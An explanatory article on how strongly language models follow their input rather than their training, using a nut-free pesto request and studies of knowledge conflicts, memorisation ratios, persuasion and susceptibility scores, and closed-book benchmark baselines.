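# How strongly language models follow their input rather than what they learned in training

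## Two sources for every answer: the input and the training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on one. The model's output draws on both the text (and sometimes the images) that someone gives it and the patterns that training has left in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network computes. These two sources usually agree, but sometimes they conflict. A model given this year's price list may still quote last year's price, and a cook who asks for a recipe without a certain ingredient may get one that includes it. Researchers can measure, and partly change, how strongly a model follows its input rather than its training in such cases.

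A small request is enough to show most of the problem. Someone types: give me a recipe for pesto without nuts.

### How a model writes a recipe

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and gives a probability to each possible next token, including 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", and 0.08 to "that". The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and computes new probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

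Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the answer. Then the probability of a whole answer y is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where the bar means "given". This is the conditional distribution of the output given the input: change x, and every possible answer may become more or less likely. Each factor also contains the model's own earlier words. Once it has written "toast the pine", the next word is almost certainly "nuts", whatever the user asked for.

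The probabilities come from raw scores called logits. The network computes one logit uᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 4 higher is about 55 times as probable.

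Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model has written "blend the basil with the" and has three candidates for the next token: "pine" with a logit of 6, "Parmesan" with 5 and "sunflower" with 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. Now suppose the words "without nuts" in the prompt lower the logit of "pine" by 3 and raise that of "sunflower" by 2. The probabilities become 9%, 67% and 24%. If the program draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, it still picks "pine" about one time in eleven, and a recipe has several places where pine nuts could appear. So the input's influence comes in degrees, and one recipe with pine nuts doesn't prove that the instruction had no influence.

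In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has two main parts. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds up their contributions in proportion to those weights. A feed-forward layer then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, and the network computes the logits from the total after the last block.

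The words "without nuts" can therefore affect an ingredient two hundred tokens later only through attention. But it is too simple to say that attention heads handle the input and feed-forward layers hold the memories. In a keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that her group could remove most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers it examined without changing the predictions much. She suspects that attention weights store knowledge too.

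### What training puts into the weights

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Most of what the model has learned about pesto comes from this stage. Following instructions requires further training. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a model that had only been pretrained was given "Translate to French: The small dog". It treated the instruction as text to continue and answered that the small dog crossed the road.

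Post-training is every change developers make to the weights after pretraining. They train the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and then on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some of these tasks require or forbid particular keywords, so a recent model may well have been trained on instructions similar to "without nuts".

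This makes the phrase "two sources" slightly misleading. Every probability depends on the whole input and the weights at once. The weights hold the tendency to obey an instruction as well as the recipe for pesto, and even the meaning of "without" comes from training. The sensible question is how the output changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. The weights do stay fixed during a chat, so, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

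### Why pesto means pine nuts

The prior is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible outputs when the relevant part of the input is missing. We can see the prior for the pesto request by deleting "without nuts". The model will then very likely write a recipe with pine nuts, because pesto recipes usually include them, as the traditional Genoese sauce does.

Recipe collections that researchers use to train cooking models also contain pesto recipes with pine nuts. The basil pesto recipe in *Inverse Cooking* (2018), a paper on generating recipes from photographs, adds pine nuts to the blender in its first step, and the one in *Learning to Substitute Ingredients in Recipes* (2023) lists them among its six ingredients. Two recipes are too few to show what is typical, and the makers of the leading chatbots don't disclose the details of their training data, but it would be surprising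 if most pesto recipes on the web left out pine nuts.

Even recipes that leave out pine nuts reinforce their link with pesto. In her web recipe *Pesto without Pine Nuts*, Laura Fuentes first explains that traditional pesto has them, then replaces them with almonds or walnuts, or with sunflower seeds for a nut-free version. The hospital BMC also mentions the traditional pine nuts before suggesting walnuts or pumpkin seeds. The training text from such pages therefore still puts "pesto" next to "pine nuts", and the replacement is often another nut, which is just as unsuitable for the person who asked for no nuts at all.

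Some priors are weaker than this. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two prompts. Each contains a statement that one person hugged another, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. The first prompt is about Harry and Voldemort, and the second is about Susie and Alia. Training text often describes Harry Potter and Voldemort as enemies, so the statement about the hug has to outweigh a strong prior. The model has learned almost nothing about Susie and Alia, so the hug should decide its answer about them.

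The input is everything the model receives when it is used, including instructions, documents, images, and earlier turns of the conversation. The word "context" is more useful for the part of the input that supplies facts, such as a document placed before a question, although many authors use it for the whole input. Prior knowledge, or parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the prior knowledge support different answers.

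Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, produce such conflicts by telling a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. Warsaw is the memory answer, which the model gives without the context, and London is the context answer. There is a conflict only if the model has both answers. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, which are old and weak by current standards, could not name the author of any book in the test without context. If such a model accepts a false author, it hasn't preferred the input to its memory, because it had no remembered answer.

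The pesto request contains an exclusion instruction, which is an instruction to leave something out. It contains no false statement, so there is no knowledge conflict in this sense. But as in the Polish example, a short piece of input goes against a strong prior.

### Four failures that look alike

When a user finds nuts in the pesto, the mistake has at least four possible explanations, which call for different fixes.

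The model may have ignored the input. If it completely ignored the words "without nuts", it would have written the same recipe without them. We can test this by removing the words and checking whether the probabilities change. One recipe isn't enough to tell because, as the invented logits illustrate, an instruction can change the probabilities a lot and the model can still sample an answer that violates it.

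The model may also use the input and then add things that the input did not supply. Suppose a user lists the basil, oil, garlic, cheese and sunflower seeds in the cupboard and asks for a pesto made from them. The recipe uses all five and adds walnuts. A reader can catch such additions by looking for each item of the answer in the input. Whether an addition is a fault depends on the request. Someone who asks for a recipe without listing ingredients wants the model to supply them from its training, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract does not want an extra clause.

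In a long answer, a model may follow its input at first and later revert to what it learned in training. The recipe may start with sunflower seeds in the blender and, eight steps later, recommend a garnish of toasted pine nuts. Evidence from long conversations makes it doubtful that the model has forgotten the input. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested conversations in which a user set a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then moved on to other requests. At several points they split the conversation into two copies, giving the model its next task in one and asking it to restate the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the rule in the first copy, it could still state the rule in the second.

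Averaged over seven models, the share of answers that both did the task and kept the rule fell only from 90.9% at the third turn of the dialogue to 90.0% at the twelfth, although Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 10 points. These results show that a model can break an instruction it is able to repeat, and that most violations start early. Because each turn was a separate answer, they don't show what happens inside a single long recipe.

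Finally, the model may otherwise follow the instruction but fail to identify an item as forbidden. A creamy pesto thinned with almond milk, for example, contains a nut product. If the model doesn't connect almond milk with nuts, a more emphatic "without nuts" may not help, but a list of forbidden products would. *ContextGuard* (2026) gives an example of such a list. The instructions to a recipe assistant rule out peanuts and dairy and name derivatives, including whey, casein, ghee, peanut flour and satay. A user then asks for a peanut butter pie. If the assistant's recipe includes ghee, a failure to connect ghee with dairy can't be the explanation, because the instructions name ghee.

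Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built 125 tasks in which a personal fact should change the answer to a question that doesn't mention it. For instance, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for macarons, which normally contain almond flour. With the personal fact in its input, GPT-5-mini answered 84.0% of the questions correctly, so missing knowledge can explain failures on at most the other 16%.

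Then the researchers stored the fact in six memory systems that let an assistant remember its user between conversations, and the best result fell to 14.4%. The systems could produce the allergy when asked about it directly. But they search for stored notes that resemble the question, and a note about tree nuts doesn't resemble a request for macarons. The decisive fact reached the model's input in no more than 12% of cases. When it is missing, the model looks to the user as if it is ignoring what it was told.

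### When the input is wrong

A model that reads the false sentence about Poland and answers "London" has followed its context perfectly but given a wrong answer. Fouilhé and colleagues compare this with the case of football's world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match learned that Argentina are the champions. If the prompt gives the new result, the model should follow it, and the same behaviour then produces the right answer.

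Whether a model should follow its input depends on the task as well as on whether the input is true. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that the same passage can help or harm depending on whether the task calls for the passage or for stored knowledge. If a leaflet places the Polish capital in London, somebody checking it for errors needs to be told what it says, while somebody booking a flight needs to know that the capital is Warsaw. A high figure for reliance on the input therefore doesn't show that a model is good unless we also know what the input was and what the user wanted from it. Getting a model to recognise when it should distrust a document is a further problem. The pesto request is simpler in this respect because a wish to avoid nuts can't be false.

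### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Comparing a model's probabilities with and without a piece of the input measures how much that piece affected the output, but not whether it affected it in the right way. Experiments that put a false statement before a question show whether the model follows its input or its training when the two openly conflict. They can't show how common such conflicts are, and Augenstein reports that they are rare in the documents that search systems retrieve.

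Researchers forbid a word in the prompt to test whether mentioning it can make the model more likely to use it. They also alter puzzles, edit images and change software libraries to test whether a model works on the problem it was given or on a familiar one that resembles it.

Some benchmarks are closer to ordinary use. In these, the model must answer from supplied documents, write recipes for people on restricted diets, or discuss news from after its training. The results show how often the model fails, but not which of the four failures is responsible when, for example, a recipe wrongly includes pine nuts.

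To find causes, researchers have to look inside the model. By recording and altering the activity of attention heads and layers, they can find which ones push an answer towards the input and which towards memory. They can trace where the tendency came from by varying the training data or method and comparing the resulting models. Testing different prompts and ways of choosing tokens shows what users can do about the tendency with the model they have.

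## Measuring how much an output depends on the input

The basic test of whether a model uses part of its input is to change that part, keep the question the same, and see whether the output changes as it should. For example, suppose a model is given a leaflet that lists a museum's closing time as five o'clock, and it answers "five" when asked when the museum closes. A researcher can then change the time in the leaflet to six o'clock and ask again. If the model still answers "five", the second answer did not come from the leaflet, and the first may not have either.

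### Why accuracy on ordinary documents is not enough

Many benchmarks supply a document, ask a question about it and check the answer, without editing the document. When the document agrees with what the model learned in training, the model could answer correctly by reading or by remembering. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model correctly answered several questions about a passage on Super Bowl 50 without seeing the passage, because the game is famous.

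A closed-book baseline shows how large this problem is: ask the same questions with the documents removed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, did this for three popular benchmarks of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. GPT-5 answered 50%, 63% and 75% of the questions with no documents at all. Across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range was 31% to 82%. They track two quantities:

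leakage error = accuracy without documents

answerability accuracy = accuracy with the right documents − accuracy without documents

On the benchmark where GPT-5 had a leakage error of 75%, providing the right documents added only 18 points. A score of 93% there is weak evidence that the model reads well, because it could have gotten 75 of those points without the documents.

Benchmarks for agents that search the web have the same weakness. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the search tools and gave each model four attempts per question. Across 24 model-benchmark pairs, the models still solved 20% to 62% of the questions, with an average of 39%.

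Sometimes testing models without the input shows that memory can't explain most of their accuracy on a benchmark. The questions in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) concern Mexican regulations, which are public documents that could well be in the training data. Models answered 16–36% of the questions correctly from memory and 97–100% with the relevant text, and no model got a question right without the text and wrong with it.

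The baseline depends on how strongly the prompt encourages the model to guess. In a closed-book test in *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model that was free not to guess got nothing right on any benchmark. When the prompt asked for its best guess, it produced most of the correct answers from memory on one benchmark. A closed-book score of zero may therefore reflect reluctance to answer. But on MexRegQA questions without evidence, a prompt that demanded an answer made a significant difference for only two of ten models, raising Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.7 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 12.5.

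Even a perfect baseline measures only what the model could have answered from memory. The model might know the closing time and still have read it off the leaflet. To find out whether it relied on memory or the leaflet, we have to change the time in the leaflet and see whether the answer changes.

### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual input is one edited so that the correct output changes while everything else stays the same. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this editing in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program takes a question whose answer is a name, date or number and replaces every occurrence of that answer in the accompanying passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. In one example, the question is whom the US fought in World War I, and the edited passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April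 1917, but the model answered "Germany".

When people tried to mark the answer in the edited passages, they picked the intended one 82% of the time, compared with 91% in the original passages. So some of a model's apparent failures may come from passages that the editing garbled.

Swapping in a false answer creates a knowledge conflict. Researchers can avoid the conflict by inventing everything, so that the model has nothing to remember. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with fictitious ones. They used hand-written rules to keep the documents coherent. For example, if an article counts fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.

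All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. When a model got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, it gave the real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, so the errors don't fit the explanation that the models had been reciting remembered answers. Familiar names seem to help models work through a document in some other way, but the experiment doesn't show how.

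A cruder edit deletes something the answer depends on. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this in *Load-Bearing Context* with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which ask the solver to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. In a puzzle on Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word. They deleted such examples and told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to answer "N/A" wherever the remaining information was not enough.

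The models rarely did so. Their average scores barely changed, but this is weak evidence because a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. The results for individual puzzles are more informative. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after the deletion, even though it had judged, when shown the answer key, that the deletion made the puzzle unsolvable. It may have remembered the published puzzles, known something of the languages, or pieced together the missing word from parts of other words. Some of these cases could also be due to chance, since each version ran only once. Right answers after such a deletion are a reason to doubt that the model relied on the puzzle's text, but they don't show how it reached those answers.

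A test can also overestimate how much a model uses its input, because a change in the input can change the answer even when the model hasn't used the input's content. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models that knew a fact were given an unrelated passage before the question, such as a text on medieval poetry before a question about a film director. In over 60% of cases, the models no longer gave the answer they knew. A careful test therefore includes an irrelevant passage as a control and checks that the answer changes to the one the input supports.

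### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarised their results in a single number, the memorisation ratio. Let m be the share of conflicts in which the model gives the memory answer and c the share in which it gives the context answer. Then

memorisation ratio = m / (m + c)

If a model gives the memory answer to 30 questions out of 100, the context answer to 60 and something else to 10, its ratio is 30/(30 + 60), or 33%. The ratio includes only questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage.

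The memorisation ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that could only copy its answers from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero, as expected, but at least 15% of its answers matched neither, as did 27% on a set of news questions. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit. Another model, which wrote its own answers, read that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it actually means "the crazy chicken") and answered "the oiled bird".

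As with the false book authors, a low ratio may also mean that the model had not memorized an answer, since it may have answered the original question correctly just by reading the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore first asked for each fact without any conflicting statement. The smallest Pythia model they used supplied 13% of the facts, and the best Ministral-3 model supplied 78%.

They also found that the wording of the question can decide the result. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never preferred the memory answer when the prompt continued with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A memorisation ratio therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and quoting it as a property of the model alone is risky.

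Finally, the ratio counts only the answer the model gives. If a sentence raises the probability of "London" from 1% to 45% but "Warsaw" is still the most likely answer, the ratio doesn't change.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues avoid this by comparing probabilities. Their scores are easiest to build up from a smaller quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which concerns one context c and one possible answer a to a question q:

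PMI(a, c) = log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the context and the answer is positive if the context makes the answer more likely, negative if it makes the answer less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. PMI is the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability with the context divided by its probability without it. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) computes this ratio for the correct answer to decide which part of a retrieved passage to keep. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) instead computes PMI between the context and the question, which doesn't require knowing the answer, and finds that it correlates with accuracy. Contrastive decoding uses a similar comparison to choose each token.

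The persuasion score ψ of a context is the average PMI over all possible answers, weighted by how probable each answer is with the context:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It is zero if the context changes nothing and positive otherwise. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms.

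The susceptibility score χ belongs to a question about a particular entity, such as Poland. It is the average persuasion score over contexts:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q)

To see what this measures, put the formula for ψ into it. If the choice of contexts doesn't depend on the question, p(c) × p(a | c, q) is the joint probability p(a, c | q). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction inside the logarithm by p(c) then gives

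χ(q) = Σ_c Σₐ p(a, c | q) × log [ p(a, c | q) / ( p(c) × p(a | q) ) ]

This is the mutual information between the context C and the answer A for a fixed question q. It equals H(A | q) − H(A | C, q), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Susceptibility is therefore how much learning the context reduces our uncertainty about the model's answer.

### An example with two contexts

In a simple example, a model is asked for the capital of Poland after one of two equally likely contexts. One context names London as the capital and the other names Warsaw, and the model always gives one of these two answers. If it answers "London" with probability 0.8 after the first context and 0 after the second, it answers "London" 40% of the time overall. The entropy of a 40/60 split is 0.97 bits. Given the context, the entropy is 0.72 bits in the first case and 0 in the second, or 0.36 on average.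 The susceptibility is the difference, 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits.

For a model that follows its input less, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0, the same calculation gives 0.47 − 0.36 = 0.11 bits. The table adds three extreme cases.

| Probability of "London" after the London sentence | Probability of "London" after the Warsaw sentence | Susceptibility (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.61 |
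| 0.2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model in the last row always contradicts its context, yet its susceptibility is as high as that of the model that always agrees. This is because susceptibility measures how much contexts change the answer, but not whether they move it toward or away from what they say.

A persuasion score depends on which other contexts the experimenter included. Du and colleagues explain in the first version of their paper that the baseline, p(a | q), is the average over the contexts in the experiment, rather than the model's output without a context. For the model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0, that average is 40% London. The London sentence therefore scores 0.48 bits and the Warsaw sentence 0.74, although the model would presumably have answered Warsaw anyway. If the baseline were instead the model's output without a context, and that output were 1%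 London, the two sentences would score about 4.6 and 0.01 bits.

### Do the scores measure what they should?

Du and colleagues tested their scores on 122 kinds of fact from YAGO, a large database, using six Pythia models. For each kind they took 50 real entities, such as Adele, and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, such as Udo König. They then wrote 600 one-sentence contexts, some plain, some assertive ("Definitely, the capital of …") and some negated.

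A persuasive context should get the model to agree with it, so the researchers checked whether contexts that produced the context answer had higher persuasion scores than contexts that left the original answer in place. Their scores were significantly higher for 59% of the kinds of fact when the question was open but only 34% when it was a yes–no question, which is modest support for the measure. Other checks gave stronger support. Contexts that mention the entity in the question scored higher than contexts that don't for nearly all kinds of fact, and the scores hardly changed with a new random sample of contexts.

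They also compared each entity's susceptibility with its memorisation ratio. Entities with a high ratio never had very high susceptibility, but those with a low ratio could have high or low susceptibility. This makes sense, because an answer that flips may have been almost certain beforehand or only slightly more likely than the alternative.

The main hypothesis was that the input changes a model's answers less when they concern things the model learned well in training. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes–no questions. The smallest model showed no such difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities. For open questions, susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the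 training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

The tendency to stick to memory more for frequently mentioned countries is less consistent in later models. Fouilhé and colleagues found it in 17 of 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models were trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, so they may know even obscure countries too well for frequency to matter. The study's word counts may also be a poor guide to Qwen's undisclosed training data.

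### Adding a direction

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, repair the missing direction by having the experimenter name a target. Their targeted persuasion score (TPS) is the distance from the model's answers to the target without the context, minus the distance with it:

TPS = W( p(· | q), σ ) − W( p(· | c, q), σ )

Here σ is the target distribution, and p(· | q) is the model's output distribution without a context. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the amount moved times the distance it moves. The experimenter sets the distance from each answer to every other answer.

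The simplest version, BasicTPS, has a single target answer and treats every wrong answer as equally far from it. The score is then the target's probability with the context minus its probability without the context, and ranges from −1 to 1. If a sentence about London raises the probability of "London" from 1% to 80%, it scores 0.79 towards London. For the contrary model in the table, a sentence about Warsaw that lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 99% to 0 scores −0.99 towards Warsaw.

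Other cost functions give partial credit when the output moves closer to the target without reaching it. When a model rates a film from 0 to 9, the cost can be the difference between two ratings divided by 9. If a glowing review raises the rating from 2 to 7 and the target is 9, the distance to the target falls from 7/9 to 2/9, and the score is the difference, about 0.56. BasicTPS would give 0 because the model still never answers 9.

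This sensitivity let Nguyen and colleagues detect a pattern that did not appear in the models' ratings. They placed one negative film review among nine positive ones and found that, in all four sizes of Qwen-2.5 they tried, the negative review had more influence in the first or last position than in the middle.

Direction mattered in a more practical test, in which a model rated sentences from British party manifestos on a left-to-right scale, with human experts' ratings as the target. Adding five example ratings to the prompt moved the model slightly towards the experts on social issues (0.062 on average) and slightly away from them on economic ones (−0.072). A score based on KL divergence would have counted both shifts as influence without distinguishing their direction.

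### Where the measures stop working

All the probability-based scores require access to the model's output probabilities, so Fouilhé and colleagues could test only models with public weights. With a closed chatbot, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count each answer, but this is slow and misses rare ones. Even with full access, Du and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues looked only at the first token of the answer to save computation. This method fails when the answer learned in training and the answer given in the context start with the same token, as "New Delhi" and "New York" do.

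Choosing the contexts is harder, because susceptibility is an average over whatever contexts the experimenter wrote. Du and colleagues found that assertive sentences are more persuasive for yes–no questions. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites Hagström and colleagues (2025), who found almost no correlation between assertiveness and whether models used real-world documents. A score from one-sentence statements about capitals may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model treats a web page or a contract.

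Long outputs are even harder to measure because TPS requires a finite list of possible answers, and nobody can list all possible recipes for pesto. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sorting free-form answers into a few categories. For the pesto request, one could generate a few hundred recipes with the words "without nuts" and a few hundred without them, then compare the share that contain nuts. This requires no access to probabilities, and the share should fall if the model follows the instruction. The comparison would miss any other effects of the words, such as recipes that leave out the garlic as well as the nuts.

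## Experiments in which a document contradicts a known fact

Two groups of researchers gave language models passages that contradicted something the models had learned in training, and got nearly opposite results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often ignored the passage and gave the answer they had learned. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models nearly always followed a passage if it was well written and nothing else contradicted it. The two groups used different passages, models and training. Researchers have since tried to work out which of these differences matter.

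### Swapped names and invented passages

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, an early Google language model. They trained one version on questions that people had typed into Google search and another on questions about news articles, then replaced the answers in the passages with different ones. The search version gave the answer it had learned in training up to 20% of the time, and the news version up to 75%, depending on the set of questions. The search version rarely gave the replacement answer more than half of the time, and the news version did so even less often.

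The high figures come mostly from questions the models were trained on. In one test of the search version, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The low figure may only mean that the model had not memorised an answer to those questions. The experiment mainly shows that a model repeats answers it was trained to give, so it is weaker evidence about facts learned from general text.

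On practised questions and ones with the same answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion, with no sign of levelling off. The ratio also depended on how the model was trained to use retrieved passages. These models had trained with one passage per question, which didn't always contain the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on the search questions and 8.5% on trivia questions for a model that had trained with many passages at once.

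Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping names produces passages too clumsy to believe. In their example, a sentence about the capital of the United States is changed to say that the capital is London and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", and a human reader might also take "London" for a misprint.

They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked each model a question without any document and recorded its answer and explanation. Then they picked a different answer and had ChatGPT invent evidence for it. A separate program checked that the passage supported the new answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, since its belief was unlikely to have been firm. Finally, the model read the false passage and chose between its original answer, the new answer and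 "uncertain". One such passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a government website, a royal palace and numerous museums.

The questions came from PopQA, a large set of questions about people, places and creative works. With two invented passages and none supporting the model's remembered answer, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. When Xie and colleagues swapped names instead, the same three models tended to keep the remembered answer. So the kind of passage makes a large difference even with the same models and questions.

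It is less clear why the invented passages work. They are more fluent, and they contain no leftover clues to the old answer, such as the Washington Monument. They also repeat the false answer. The short Néma passage, for example, calls the town the capital three times. Repetition alone can be very effective. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Pythia models a false capital in two identical sentences instead of one, models of every size preferred the false answer in 85% to 97% of cases. Most later papers call the invented passages "coherent", which may overstate the role of fluency.

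The results changed again when the models also saw a passage supporting the memory answer. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 65.4% and ChatGPT's was 43.0%. GPT-4 still kept the memory answer about half of the time when two passages opposed it and one supported it. The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. PaLM 2's ratio was 38.6% when the passage supporting the memory answer came first and 72.2% when it came last.

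Xie and colleagues also shortened one of the two passages to a bare statement of its answer. ChatGPT chose the false answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were full length, but only 18.8% when the passage for the false answer was shortened. Shortening the passage for the memory answer made almost no difference. A model seems to need more evidence to give up an answer than to keep it, at least when its input includes support for both answers.

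### Small errors and absurd ones

If every document in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring documents. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) avoids this by including true documents that correct the model's mistakes. It has 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. Wu, Wu and Zou changed the answers in these documents by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names in three stages, so that "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", then "Bilgorn Grevalle", then "Blob Lawnface".

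One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It used the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Models generally adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from their own. They were also less likely to adopt it if they had given their own answer a high probability beforehand.

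When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o took the document's answer 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 63% of the time. The abstract's figure of over 60% applies only to these two models. The other four ranged from 31% for Claude Opus to 53% for Llama-3. In the opposite case, where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, all six models used the document 79% to 90% of the time and kept their wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time.

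GPT-4o and Claude Opus both used about 90% of the correct documents, but Opus accepted only half as many of the wrong ones as GPT-4o did. So a model can accept fewer wrong documents without rejecting more correct ones. It may do some of this without judging the document at all, because a model is probably less confident where its memory is wrong, and low confidence makes it more likely to follow any document.

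### One false sentence

All of these models are now old. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a May 2026 study by an independent researcher, used newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The researcher took 450 questions from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, the researcher drew a false answer of the right kind at random and stated it in one confident sentence. Some of these sentences were absurd, such as one that named John Farrow, who died in 1963, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008.

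In the simplest condition, the model received the false sentence followed by the question. In another, it first answered the question without the sentence. With that answer kept in the conversation as its own reply, it then received a message containing a statement that a new source disagreed, the false sentence and the question again. In a separate test on 100 of the questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

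| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The high rates in the first column partly reflect gaps in what the models had learned. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. If a model hasn't learned who directed an obscure film, it is reasonable for it to take the answer from the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and GPT-5.5 both followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time even for the most viewed subjects. Another reason may be that a single sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise.

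An explicit instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to rely only on the document, they followed it essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always ignored the same false sentence. So their near-total agreement with that sentence in the first column doesn't mean it had erased or overpowered what they knew. DeepSeek and Llama were much worse at obeying the instruction to use their own knowledge.

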